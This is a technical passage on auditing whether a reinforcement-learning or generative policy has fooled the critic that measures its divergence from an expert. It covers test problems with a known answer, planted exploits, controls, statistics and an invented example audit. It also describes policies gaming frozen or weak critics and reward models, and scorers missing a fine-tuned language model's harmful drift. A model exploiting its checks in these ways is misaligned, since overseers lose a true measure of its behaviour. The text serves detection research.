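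The main advantage of a side critic is that it can help the auditor spot a problem while there is still time to act. Danihelka and colleagues used their independent critic this way to help detect overfitting. The auditor can log the gap between the side critic's estimate and the training critic's after each round of critic updates. A brief gap may only be lag. If the gap keeps growing over several rounds, the auditor can pause the run and train fresh critics on the latest checkpoint. A steady gap near zero is less informative, because both critics may have the same fault.

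Acting on these warnings makes the side critic less independent, even though its output never enters the reward. Suppose the designers keep whichever of 20 checkpoints it scores best. Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the best of K candidates overstates quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, if the scoring errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. If that distribution's standard deviation is 0.05 nats, the chosen checkpoint could look up to 0.12 nats closer to the expert than it is, on average. The final audit therefore needs a critic that played no part in the choice.

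## Testing the audit where the true divergence is known

In a real run, the auditor can check critics only against other critics. If they all miss the same difference, the scores won't show it. A known-divergence setting is a test problem where the auditor can compute the true divergence exactly or to any desired precision. Running the whole audit on that problem shows whether it gives the right answer there.

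### Problems with a known answer

Normal distributions are the simplest choice. Write N(μ, σ²) for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For a policy that produces N(μ₁, σ₁²) and a reference N(μ₀, σ₀²),

KL(policy‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½.

When coordinates are independent, their KLs add up. If X and Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9. Ten independent pairs of this kind have 8.3 nats in total.

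Real behaviour rarely follows a normal distribution, but the auditor can make a test built from normal distributions more realistic without changing the true divergence. Passing every sample from both distributions through the same invertible function preserves the density ratio at each outcome, because the function stretches both densities by the same factor. KL, JS, chi-squared and total variation therefore stay the same, though the critic's task can become much harder. For example, cubing every sample turns a log ratio that was linear in x into one that is linear in the cube root of the new value. Mutual information stays the same even if X and Y go through different invertible functions. Wasserstein-1 can change because it depends on distances between outcomes.

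Small decision processes come closer to reinforcement learning. Let d₀(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P_π(s|s′) the probability of moving from s′ to s under policy π. The discounted share of time d(s) that the policy spends in each state satisfies

d(s) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s|s′) d(s′).

This is one linear equation per state, or (I − γP_πᵀ)d = (1 − γ)d₀ in matrix form. Standard software solves it directly for d, and the occupancy measure is then μ_π(s, a) = d(s)π(a|s).

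Suppose an agent starts at home, leaves with probability q at each step and can never return. The discounted fraction of time it spends at home is d(home) = (1 − γ)/[1 − γ(1 − q)]. With γ = 0.99, this is 91% for a base policy with q = 0.001 and 50% for a trained policy with q = 0.01. If the two policies act alike after leaving, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base is 0.559 nats over state-action pairs, but only 0.014 nats over actions at home. An auditor can train critics on samples from the two policies and check how close their estimates come to 0.559.

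In a contextual bandit, each episode has one step, in which a context arrives and the policy picks an action. If the logs record the action probabilities of the policy that collected the data, the auditor can sum over the actions in each context, and the only sampling error comes from which contexts appeared. For a policy π and a logging policy π₀, the sum Σ_a π(a|x)²/π₀(a|x) equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. For example, if π picks two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and π₀ picks each with probability 0.5, the sum is 1.64 and the divergence is 0.64.

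Normalising flows, such as the Real NVPs that Danihelka and colleagues used, give exact densities for image-like data, so averaging ln p(x) − ln q(x) over samples from P estimates KL(P‖Q) without bias.

Even a full-sized simulator can provide a known answer if another trained network serves as the expert. The auditor can read both networks' action probabilities, and the environment's transition probabilities cancel in Ke and colleagues' formula, so the auditor can estimate the trajectory KL without a critic. The trajectory KL is an upper bound on the KL between the undiscounted state-action distributions, for which a state-action critic gives a lower bound.

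### A linear critic and a change of variance

Let the reference be N(0, 1), and let the critic be linear, T(x) = ax + b. The constant b cancels in the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Since ln E[e^(ax)] = a²/2 under the reference, a policy with mean μ gets the estimate aμ − a²/2. This estimate is largest at a = μ, where it equals μ²/2 regardless of the policy's variance.

Suppose the proxy reward is x² and the critic's divergence estimate serves as a penalty. The policy starts at N(1, 1), where the expected reward is 2 and the estimate is 0.5. This estimate is exact because the log density ratio is x − ½, which a linear critic can represent. The policy then moves to N(0, 9). The expected reward rises to 9 and the estimate falls to 0, but the true KL rises to −ln 3 + 9/2 − ½ = 2.90. The slack between the true KL and the estimate therefore grows from 0 to 2.90.

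More training can't improve this critic, because it is already the best linear critic at both the start and the end of the run. A fresh linear critic would also estimate the divergence as 0, as would every critic in a linear ensemble, so the gap between the original and fresh critics would be zero. A quadratic critic can represent the true log ratio, (4/9)x² − ln 3, and with unlimited data it would estimate the divergence as 2.90.

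With limited data, the quadratic critic has a problem of its own. For a policy N(0, σ²), the density ratio is r(x) = (1/σ) exp[½x²(1 − 1/σ²)], and its second moment under the reference is

E[r²] = 1/[σ√(2 − σ²)] for σ² < 2.

If the reference is N(0, 1) and the policy is N(0, σ²), the variance of their density ratio over reference samples becomes infinite once σ² reaches 2, where the KL is only 0.153 nats. From that point on, averages of the ratio over reference samples are unreliable. When the policy is N(0, 9), outcomes beyond ±3.29 contribute 27% of the ratio's mean, but 1,000 reference draws contain only about one of them. A sample that missed them all would average about 0.73 instead of 1, making the KL estimate about 0.32 nats too high.

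Test accuracy avoids this problem. The best classifier attributes every sample beyond ±1.57 to the policy and is right 74% of the time, which implies a total variation of 0.48. Even a one-sided rule that attributes only samples above 1.57 to the policy is right 62% of the time, which gives a lower bound of 0.24.

### Pairs with a known transport cost

For Wasserstein-1, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, start from a perfect critic and work backwards. They choose a function u whose output never changes faster than its input. They then create the second distribution by moving each sample x to a point T(x) where u is lower by exactly the distance moved. It follows that

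E[u(x)] − E[u(T(x))] = E‖x − T(x)‖.

The left side can't exceed W₁, because u is a permissible critic. The right side can't be less than W₁, because T is one way of moving the probability from one distribution to the other. Since the two sides are equal, both are W₁. In one dimension, for example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, u(x) = x and T(x) = x². The average distance moved is ½ − ⅓ = 1/6, which is W₁.

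In many dimensions, Korotin and colleagues build u from "funnels". Each funnel is the distance to a randomly placed centre plus a constant, and u takes the lowest funnel's value at each point. Samples slide along straight lines towards the centres. The starting samples were either uniform in a cube of up to 128 dimensions or images from a trained generator with a little noise added. These are the results for 64 × 64 faces, which have 12,288 dimensions:

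| Method | Estimated W₁, 1 funnel (true 58.24) | Gradient cosine | Estimated W₁, 16 funnels (true 29.78) | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | far above 100 | 0.35 | far above 100 | 0.48 |
| Gradient penalty | 212.07 | 0.96 | 64.38 | 0.92 |
| Spectral normalisation | 178.77 | 0.36 | 78.77 | 0.42 |
| Critic with a learned transport map | 37.92 | 0.97 | 41.24 | 0.92 |
| Exact matching of 4,096 samples, no network | 66.03 | 0.64 | 53.54 | 0.25 |

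The cosine compares the direction in which a critic would push each sample with the best direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A generator trains on those directions and never uses the distance estimate, so the gradient-penalty critic could guide a generator well while overestimating the distance by a factor of 3.6. On 32 × 32 photographs with 16 funnels, one batch-based method estimated the distance more accurately than the gradient penalty did (24.36 against 36.16, with a true value of 18.82), but its cosine was only 0.09. Korotin and colleagues conclude that none of these methods should count as a good estimator of W₁, though many could still help to minimise it.

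A critic with steepness limit K can give a reading of at most K·W₁, so a reading 3.6 times the true distance means a limit of at least 3.6, apart from sampling error. Across the four image pairs, the gradient-penalty critic's readings were 3.6, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.9 times the true distance, although the penalty strength was the same each time. Because this factor varies, an auditor can't correct the readings by dividing by a constant, and one who compares such critics at two checkpoints could mistake a change in steepness for a change in distance.

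The benchmark also exposed a design mistake in a standard image critic. The network ends in a function that keeps its output between −1 and 1, and with that function it learned nothing useful (the cosine was about 0). If P is uniform between −a and 0 and Q is uniform between 0 and a, the best critic is −x, which such a network can't represent when a is greater than 1.

An earlier benchmark by an overlapping team, *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (Korotin, Genevay and colleagues, 2021), covers Wasserstein-2, which measures each sample's move as half the squared distance. Moving a distribution by the gradient of a convex function always gives the smallest average squared distance for reaching the resulting distribution. The team therefore chooses the convex function first, as a neural network with restricted weights, and applies its gradient to samples.

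Each method was scored on its transport map rather than its estimate of the distance. A perfect map has an error of 0%, and a map that sends every sample to the average has an error of 100%. In two dimensions every neural method had an error of 5% or less, so that check alone would have passed them all. In 256 dimensions the errors ranged from 2.6% to 88.2%, and the worst method did worse than a simple linear map, which had an error of 67.4%.

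### Training against a critic on synthetic data

Static pairs test an estimator but involve no policy that could exploit it. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) trained generators on synthetic data whose distribution they knew. The data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, and their positions along it were normally distributed. The generator had the same form, so a formula gave the squared Fréchet distance between the generated and true distributions, which in one dimension is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². They trained each generator for 200,000 steps, with five discriminator updates per step, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each setting.

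One experiment trained a generator on Arjovsky and colleagues' example of two parallel lines. The generator reached the data even though the JS divergence is constant until the lines coincide and so provides no gradient. It trained on −ln D instead of ln(1 − D), a variant Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended because its gradient stays strong when the discriminator easily rejects the samples.

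This result complicates the definition of a fooled critic. If a critic's JS estimate had fallen as the lines drew together, the true JS would not have fallen with it. An auditor who checked only JS would have concluded that the generator was exploiting the critic, when the generator was in fact improving. In a setting like this, the auditor should also compute an exact distance that depends on how close the samples are to the target.

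More critic training did not always help. Fedus and colleagues got a worse fit with 100 discriminator updates per generator step than with one, five or ten. A gradient penalty on the discriminator reduced the harm.

In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, a perfect generator existed by design. One dataset came from a fixed random network that multiplied 1,024 noise values by a matrix and added constants. A generator of the same form could have copied it exactly, but training did not find that copy. After each run, the study trained a new classifier and a new critic for 100,000 iterations each. A simple classifier about as complex as the discriminator could accurately tell real samples from generated ones, even when the measured distances were small. The study tracked the Fréchet distance during training. When the generator is also a single matrix, both distributions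 are normal, so an auditor could compute the exact KL divergence and measure how much of it the new classifier missed.

A bandit study compares training against a critic with training on the divergence itself. Wu and Wang had proposed learning a policy from logged decisions while using an f-GAN critic, which gives a lower bound on the divergence, to keep the new policy close to the logging policy. *A Simpler Alternative to Variational Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Bakker, Gupta and Oosterhuis, 2024) replaces the critic with the sum over actions described earlier.

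In their cleanest test, they trained policies only to minimise divergence from the logging policy, so the trained policies should earn the same expected reward as the logging policy. They repeated each experiment ten times on simulated data. Policies trained on the direct sum came close to the logging policy's reward, though the differences were statistically significant. More data brought these policies closer. Policies trained against the f-GAN critic failed to match the logging policy's reward, and the only effect of more data was to reduce the variation between runs in some cases. On a task with 25 actions, the full f-GAN method did significantly worse than the logging policy.

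The results contradict Wu and Wang's, and Bakker and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. The published code had a bug that let information leak between two parts of the training. It also lacked a threshold described in the original paper, which ends the divergence step once the estimate is low enough. If the estimate is a lower bound, this rule can end the step too early, because a loose bound also makes the estimate low.

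The study suggests that a critic can be a poor substitute for a divergence that can be computed directly, but it doesn't show that the policies exploited the critic. Two policies can earn the same reward with different actions, and the f-GAN policies may have failed because adversarial training was unstable. Recording both the critic's estimate and the directly computed divergence after every update would separate these explanations. If a policy were exploiting the critic, the estimate would fall while the computed divergence did not.

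### Planting exploits and counting errors

To learn how often an audit is right, the auditor needs runs in which the policy has fooled the critic by a known amount and runs in which it has not.

1. Choose a known-divergence setting, and match the number of trajectories, the critic designs and the stopping rule to those of the real audit.
2. Create exploited runs. Weaken the training critic, for example by hiding one feature of the state or by freezing it halfway through, and let the policy train against it. Use the exact divergence to measure how much slack the run added.
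3. Create clean runs whose reported estimates fall by the same amount but whose true divergence falls too.
4. Give both kinds to an auditor who doesn't know which is which.
5. Choose the alarm threshold on one set of runs, and count errors on another.

The detection rate is the share of exploited runs that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that do.

The normal example shows what the results might look like. Suppose every policy starts at N(1, 1) and ends with a mean of 0.2, so the linear critic's estimate always falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The variance stays at 1 in clean runs and grows in exploited ones. To keep the calculation exact, the audit uses only the sample variance of the final policy's output, which a quadratic critic can use but a linear one can't. The audit raises an alarm when this variance exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

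| Final variance | Reported KL | True KL | Slack | Alarms with 10 draws | Alarms with 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 26% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 49% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 90% | over 99.9% |

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the size of the exploit and the amount of data. With ten draws, this audit misses about half of the exploits that add 0.15 nats of slack. An audit that compares one linear critic with another has nothing to detect in any row, however many draws it uses.

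The number of planted runs limits the precision of the rates. If the audit detects 45 of 50 exploits, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 79% to 96%. If it raises no alarm in 50 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%.

Some of the clean runs should look suspicious, such as runs whose training critic has heavy dropout or receives few updates. If all the clean runs are easy to recognize as clean, the measured false-alarm rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

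The exploits also need to vary. A policy that the auditor places by hand at N(0, 9) tests whether fresh critics detect a change of variance, but an optimiser may find faults the auditor never thought of. More of these faults are covered if policies train against several critics, each weakened in a different way. In a gridworld, the auditor could hide from the critic whether a door is open and reward the policy for going through it, then solve the linear system for the occupancy measure to find how far it has moved.

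### How far toy results carry over

Failing a toy test is usually more informative than passing one. If an audit misses a threefold increase in standard deviation in one dimension, there is little reason to trust it to find a similar change in a robot's movements. Passing shows only that the audit works on the kind of difference tested.

A toy problem can also be harder than the real one. In the Wasserstein-1 benchmark, Korotin and colleagues were surprised to find the image pairs easier than some pairs with far fewer dimensions. They suggest this is because images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, even though each has thousands of pixel values. Matching the number of dimensions is therefore a poor way to match difficulty. The overlap between the distributions and the number of independent trajectories are better guides. Korotin and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their pairs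 reflect real use. They report a single training run for each result, but say that repeats mostly showed the same pattern.

The way a test is built can favour one kind of critic. Korotin and colleagues built their Wasserstein-2 pairs with convex networks and warn that this may slightly favour methods that use such networks. Normal distributions favour quadratic critics, which can represent the log ratio exactly. Disguising the data with an invertible map removes some of that advantage. An auditor who tuned a critic only on normally distributed data would overestimate its detection rate.

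The Wasserstein-2 study also found that accuracy on the benchmark did not predict success in training image generators. One method's map had an error far above 100% on two of the three face pairs, and its gradients were nearly at right angles to the correct ones, yet a generator trained with it produced good faces. Korotin and colleagues suspect that the method approximates some other measure of dissimilarity. Generators trained with the accurate methods produced blurrier or otherwise worse images. One of these methods gave accurate gradients on the benchmark but inaccurate ones during generator training, probably because the benchmark's distributions spread through the whole space, while those of real and generated images do not.

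Good images are therefore weak evidence that a critic measures the intended divergence, and a critic that is accurate on fixed pairs may not stay accurate when trained against a policy. The calibration runs should include that training, preferably in the same environment as the real audit. If the expert is a trained network, the auditor can plant exploits in that environment and still compute the trajectory KL. This test can't be run with human demonstrators, because nobody can directly read their action probabilities.

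## Combining the measurements into a verdict

A single result is rarely enough to tell whether a policy has fooled its critic, because every pattern of estimates has more than one explanation. For each pattern, the table gives the most likely explanation, the main alternative and a measurement that would distinguish them. "Low" and "high" refer to the estimated divergence, so a low value means the policy looks close to the expert.

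| Pattern | Leading explanation | Main rival | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training critic low, fresh critics high | The policy exploited the training critic | The training critic lags, or was weak throughout | Give the training critic extra updates, then compare the gap with a control policy's |
| All critics low, but exact value high in a matched known-divergence setting | The critics share a blind spot | They had too little data to learn the difference | Add data first, then change the critics' inputs and architecture |
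| Fresh critics well above the training critic from the first checkpoint on | The training critic's design or schedule makes its bound loose | Exploitation began before the first checkpoint | Audit a checkpoint from the first few updates, and a control policy |
| Held-out critics disagree with one another | Some give looser bounds than others | Memorisation inflates the highest values | Refit them all on the audited policy's samples and score them on untouched data |
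| All estimates fall together | The policy moved closer to the expert | Every critic misses the same difference | Plant exploits in a matched known-divergence setting |

The first pattern also appears in privacy research, where an encoder is trained to hide an attribute from a classifier. The classifier acts as a critic by trying to separate the encoded data of two groups. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods for hiding the wearer's gender in motion-sensor recordings. On a normalised accuracy scale, the classifiers trained alongside the encoders scored between 0% and 18%, while new classifiers trained afterwards scored between 56% and 66%. The original classifiers therefore missed much of the gender information left in the encoded data, but these scores don't show why.

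Adlam and colleagues found the same ambiguity with image generators. When the training critic was small, the generator brought that critic's loss to zero without lowering a held-out critic's estimate. They interpret this mainly as underfitting by the training critic, but add that it could also be called a kind of overfitting by the generator. The held-out critic had the same architecture, so size alone could not explain the gap.

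Critics can share a blind spot because they all receive the same limited view of the behaviour. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparable case that didn't involve divergence critics. He fine-tuned a language model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step, two automated scorers found no change in its answers until the harmful share reached 90%. Measurements of its internal activations changed steadily as that share rose, and so did its answers when he switched the reasoning off. A third scorer of the same answers would probably have missed the change too.

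A gap that stays constant from the first checkpoint may have a trivial cause. If the expert's actions were stored to two decimal places and the policy's to seven, any competent fresh critic can tell them apart. The difference is real but irrelevant, and rounding both sets to two places removes it.

Disagreement between critics can come from their size. In Adlam and colleagues' tests, one generator appeared closer to its own training images than to unseen ones when measured with the smallest new critics, but not with larger ones. Disagreement can also come from critics memorising their training data. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), large critics trained on only 1,000 digits gave estimates that diverged between training and validation images.

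### The unconfirmed share

The unconfirmed share is the part of the reported improvement that fresh critics do not find:

unconfirmed share = 1 − (fall in the fresh critics' estimate) / (fall in the training critic's estimate).

It is 0 if both estimates fall equally and 1 if the fresh estimate doesn't fall at all. It exceeds 1 if the fresh estimate rises.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder on tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the encoded text. Without adversarial training, a new classifier was right 64.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With it, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier of the same architecture still reached 56.0%. If we count 49.0% as chance, the reported fall is 14.5 points and the confirmed fall is 8.5, so roughly 41% of the reported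 fall is unconfirmed. For gender, in another of their tasks, the share is roughly 83%. The new classifier for race reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training, so testing on the old data had understated how much information about race remained.

The ratio is unstable when the reported fall is small. If the training critic's estimate falls by 0.02 and the fresh estimate by 0.01 ± 0.02, the ratio could be anywhere from −50% to 150%. In that case, the difference between the two falls is more informative.

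Both estimates are also lower bounds, so the share overstates the problem if fresh critics missed more of the divergence early in the run than late, and understates it if they missed more of it late in the run.

The share also doesn't measure how far the policy still is from the expert. Grnarova and colleagues trained a generator that converged to a single class of digit. Its duality gap stayed flat at a value above zero, so an auditor who looked only at changes in the gap would have found nothing wrong.

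### Two controls

One control is a policy that never trained against a critic but is about as far from the expert as the audited policy is. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, can produce such a policy. The auditor saves clones at several stages of training and picks one for which a fresh critic's divergence estimate matches its estimate for the audited policy.

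The original training critic never saw the clone's samples, so using it to score the clone would be unfair. The auditor therefore trains a new critic alongside the cloning run, with the original architecture and number of updates per round, and never lets its output affect the clone. The gap between this critic's score and those of fresh critics shows how large a gap the architecture and training schedule produce without exploitation. Several clones are better than one because policies equally far from the expert can differ from it in ways that are not equally easy to detect.

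The other control is the lag test, in which a copy of the training critic gets extra updates while the policy stays fixed. The gap counts as lag only if it closes and stays closed once normal training resumes. A gap that remains after thousands of updates suggests a more persistent error.

The optimiser can also get stuck. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* explains that a discriminator resumed from its current weights may sit at a point where its gradient is zero, so extra updates change nothing even though better discriminators exist. To avoid this, the paper adds a little random noise to the weights before training resumes.

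### Intervals, seeds and sample size

The auditor can get an interval for any of these quantities, including the unconfirmed share, by bootstrapping:

1. Draw trajectories at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Do this separately for the expert and the policy.
2. Recompute every critic's estimate on this resampled set, and then the quantity of interest.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

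Resampling single steps instead of whole trajectories gives the wrong variance. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on estimates of a policy's expected reward. In one gridworld, the true variance was 0.45. Resampling trajectories gave 0.44 and resampling steps gave 0.082. In another, the true variance was 0.16, and the two methods gave 0.16 and 0.39, so resampling steps can make the variance too low or too high. Even resampling trajectories is unreliable when there are few of them, as *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

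A formula can replace the bootstrap for simple averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives one that accounts for related test items. On a reading test with several questions per passage, it gave a standard error three times as large as the usual formula's. He also recommends analysing the difference between two models item by item, a method that suits two critics scoring the same samples.

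These intervals describe one policy. A claim about the training method needs several complete runs, because initialisation, exploration and even hardware can change the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals for a single Atari game needed 20 to 30 runs to be reliable, while *Position* (2024) recommends at least 100 per algorithm and environment. An auditor who can complete only five runs should list all five results and not rely on a bootstrap interval.

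Testing many critics raises the chance of a false alarm. If a policy matched the expert exactly and ten critics each had an independent 5% chance of a significant result, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Holm's procedure corrects for this. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison that was run, including those that a user might prefer to leave out. The auditor needs no correction if they use the early-stopping data to pick one critic and test only that one.

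For sample size, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give an approximate formula. If a critic's expected accuracy is ½ + ε and the test set has n independent samples, the probability of detecting the difference is

power ≈ Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. With ε = 0.05 and n = 620, the bracket is 0.85 and the power is 80%. So about 620 independent samples, counting both classes, can detect an accuracy of 0.55 against 0.50. An accuracy of 0.60 needs about 150 samples, and 0.52 needs about 3,900. With only 40 trajectories, the accuracy must be about 0.69.

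Accuracy doesn't reflect how confident the critic was, so tests based on it have less power to detect a difference. In simulations in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt and Benjamini, 2016), these tests missed differences that purpose-built statistical tests detected. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) reports a smaller loss of power, but warns that the loss may matter when samples are few.

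### An invented audit from start to finish

The figures in this example are invented. A simulated robot imitates an older controller, which the auditor can run as often as needed. The training log records a lower bound on total variation, 2A − 1, where A is the training critic's accuracy. The bound fell from 0.56 to 0.06 during training.

The auditor tests an early checkpoint and the final one. For each, the test set contains one randomly chosen step from each of 1,000 new expert trajectories and 1,000 new policy trajectories, for a total of 2,000 independent samples. The auditor uses the early-stopping data to pick one of five fresh critics, all with the same architecture as the training critic.

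| | Correct, early | Bound, early | Correct, final | Bound, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training critic | 1,560 | 0.56 | 1,060 | 0.06 |
| Fresh critic | 1,620 | 0.62 | 1,440 | 0.44 |

The reported fall is 0.50 and the fresh fall is 0.18, so the unconfirmed share is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 64%. Its 95% interval runs from 54% to 74%.

On the final test set of 2,000 samples, the fresh critic alone was right on 620 and the training critic alone on 240. The critics therefore differed on 43% of samples, and their accuracy gap is 0.19, with a standard error of √[(0.43 − 0.19²)/2,000] = 0.014. Doubling both figures converts them to total variation, which gives a gap of 0.38 with a standard error of 0.028. The 95% interval is 0.38 ± 0.055. The early gap was only 0.06.

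The auditor then runs four checks:

- A fresh critic trained to separate two sets of the expert's own trajectories gets 1,016 of 2,000 right. Significance would require 1,037, so the procedure finds no difference where none exists.
- After 5,000 extra updates, the training critic gets 1,140 right on the final test set, or 1,150 if the auditor first adds noise to its weights. Its bound rises to at most 0.15, so lag explains no more than 0.09 of the gap.
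- For a cloned policy at a similar distance, a fresh critic gets 1,430 right and a critic trained on the run's usual schedule gets 1,350. Their bounds differ by 0.08, far less than 0.38.
- Doubling the fresh critics' training data raises the early bound to 0.64 and the final one to 0.46. The fresh fall is still 0.18.

The last check matters because the lower bounds alone can't prove that slack grew. Total variation at the early checkpoint was at least 0.62 but could have been 0.94. The reported fall of 0.50 would then be correct, and the fresh critics would have missed 0.32 more at the early checkpoint than at the final one. Doubling their data gave no sign of this but can't rule it out.

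The auditor concludes that the final policy's total variation from the expert is at least 0.40, allowing for sampling error, and that the training critic's value of 0.06 is far too low. About two-thirds of the reported improvement does not appear when measured with fresh critics. Critic exploitation is the best-supported explanation for most of the 0.38 gap, since lag and the critic's usual slack together account for at most about 0.17 of it. The conclusion applies to this policy, not the training method, because the auditor examined only one run.

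### What a written audit should report

Another team needs enough detail to repeat the measurements and to judge what they could have missed:

- The divergence, the order of its arguments, the unit of comparison and the weight on each step, along with any settings that affect behaviour, such as action noise.
- Which checkpoints the auditor examined, and why those.
- The number of trajectories in each part of the data as well as the number of steps, and which demonstrations the original run had used.
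- Each critic's architecture, loss, training data, random seed and stopping rule, and whether any policy trained against it.
- Every critic's score on every test sample, with a trajectory label, so that others can recompute paired differences and intervals.
- The results of both controls and of the test on two samples from the same source.
- Detection and false-alarm rates from planted exploits, with the size of each exploit.
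- The number of comparisons the auditor ran, the correction applied and any thresholds fixed before opening the test data.
- For a finding of "no change", the largest change that the audit could have missed, which Kaplan makes a standard part of his method.
- The conclusion, with the rival explanations that the evidence has not excluded.

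## Penalties for straying from a reference policy

A designer who already has an acceptable policy can let a new one pursue more reward and charge it for behaving differently. If a critic estimates the divergence, a policy that fools the critic gets the extra reward without paying the full charge. Laidlaw and colleagues named their version of this penalty Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It maximises

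J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref),

where J(π, R̃) is the average proxy reward over the new policy's occupancy measure μ_π, μ_ref is the occupancy measure of the trusted reference policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the penalty guarantees

The theory assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere they may differ by any amount. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the reference policy. Then

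proxy = r × true + √(1 − r²) × W,

where W has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Write ρ for the density ratio μ_π/μ_ref. The average of any function f changes by E_ref[(ρ − 1)f] between the reference policy and the new one, so

proxy gain = r × true gain + √(1 − r²) E_ref[(ρ − 1)W].

Since E_ref[(ρ − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last average to √χ². Rearranging gives

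true gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √χ²].

In the proxy's original units, this is ORPO's objective with λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy.

Suppose r = 0.6, the proxy gain is 1.8 and the critic reports a chi-squared of 4. Then the true reward has apparently risen by at least (1.8 − 0.8 × 2)/0.6 = 0.33. If chi-squared is really 9, the lower bound is −1, so the new policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

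The same inequality supplies a check that needs no critic. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that chi-squared is at least the square of the proxy gain. If a policy has raised its average proxy reward by three standard deviations, chi-squared is at least 9, and a critic that reports 2 is wrong. More generally, for any function f of the state and action,

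χ² ≥ (E_π[f] − E_ref[f])² / Var_ref[f].

An auditor can use a fresh critic's output as f and evaluate the right-hand side on test data. Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound on the chi-squared divergence, unlike the usual estimate.

### From the discriminator's output to the charge

The usual estimate comes from a discriminator d(s, a) that minimises

E_ref[ln(1 + e^d)] + E_π[ln(1 + e^(−d))].

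The best discriminator again gives the density ratio, here as e^d = ρ. High outputs here mark the new policy's behaviour, the reverse of Goodfellow's convention. Both occupancy measures sum to one, so

χ² = Σ μ_ref (ρ − 1)² = Σ μ_ref ρ² − 1 = Σ μ_π ρ − 1 ≈ mean of (e^d − 1) over the new policy's samples.

Differentiating ORPO's objective shows what the policy pays. At each pair, it trains on the reward

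R̃(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) e^d(s, a).

A discriminator that outputs the same value everywhere therefore charges every pair equally, and the penalty has no effect on behaviour.

Partial underfitting also weakens the penalty. In the earlier example of an agent that leaves home and can't return, the exact chi-squared divergence between the two policies is 2.05, so the penalty should be 1.43λ. If an undertrained discriminator outputs only half of each log ratio, the estimated divergence falls to 0.55 and the penalty to 0.74λ.

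The largest errors can occur at pairs that the reference policy never visits. The true chi-squared divergence is infinite if the new policy visits even one of them, but the discriminator's output d is finite there. If the new policy spends 0.025% of its time at such pairs and d is 0 on them, they add 0.00025 to the average of e^d. For them to add 1, d would have to be 8.3.

### Freezing the discriminator

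A policy can easily exploit a discriminator that is trained once and then frozen, although freezing it would save computation. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show a similar problem with reward networks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained each network on 52,326 comparisons between trajectories and then trained a policy on its output. In a task where a robot arm must reach a target, the network ranked 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but the policy learned to fold the arm and spin. The network gave this policy a reward of 45.0 and gave a policy trained on the true reward 3.4, but their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6 respectively. Irrelevant input features made the problem worse and moved the policy further, in KL divergence, from the network's training data.

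A frozen discriminator can't reliably penalize a policy for leaving the training data. If it was trained to separate the reference policy from an early policy B, it indicates only whether a later policy is closer to the reference than to B. A critic borrowed from another run has the same limitation. The policy can lower the penalty by moving away from B in almost any direction. If the divergence estimate goes negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, and increasing its weight λ makes the bonus larger. Tuning λ therefore can't replace updating the discriminator.

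### ORPO's undertrained discriminator

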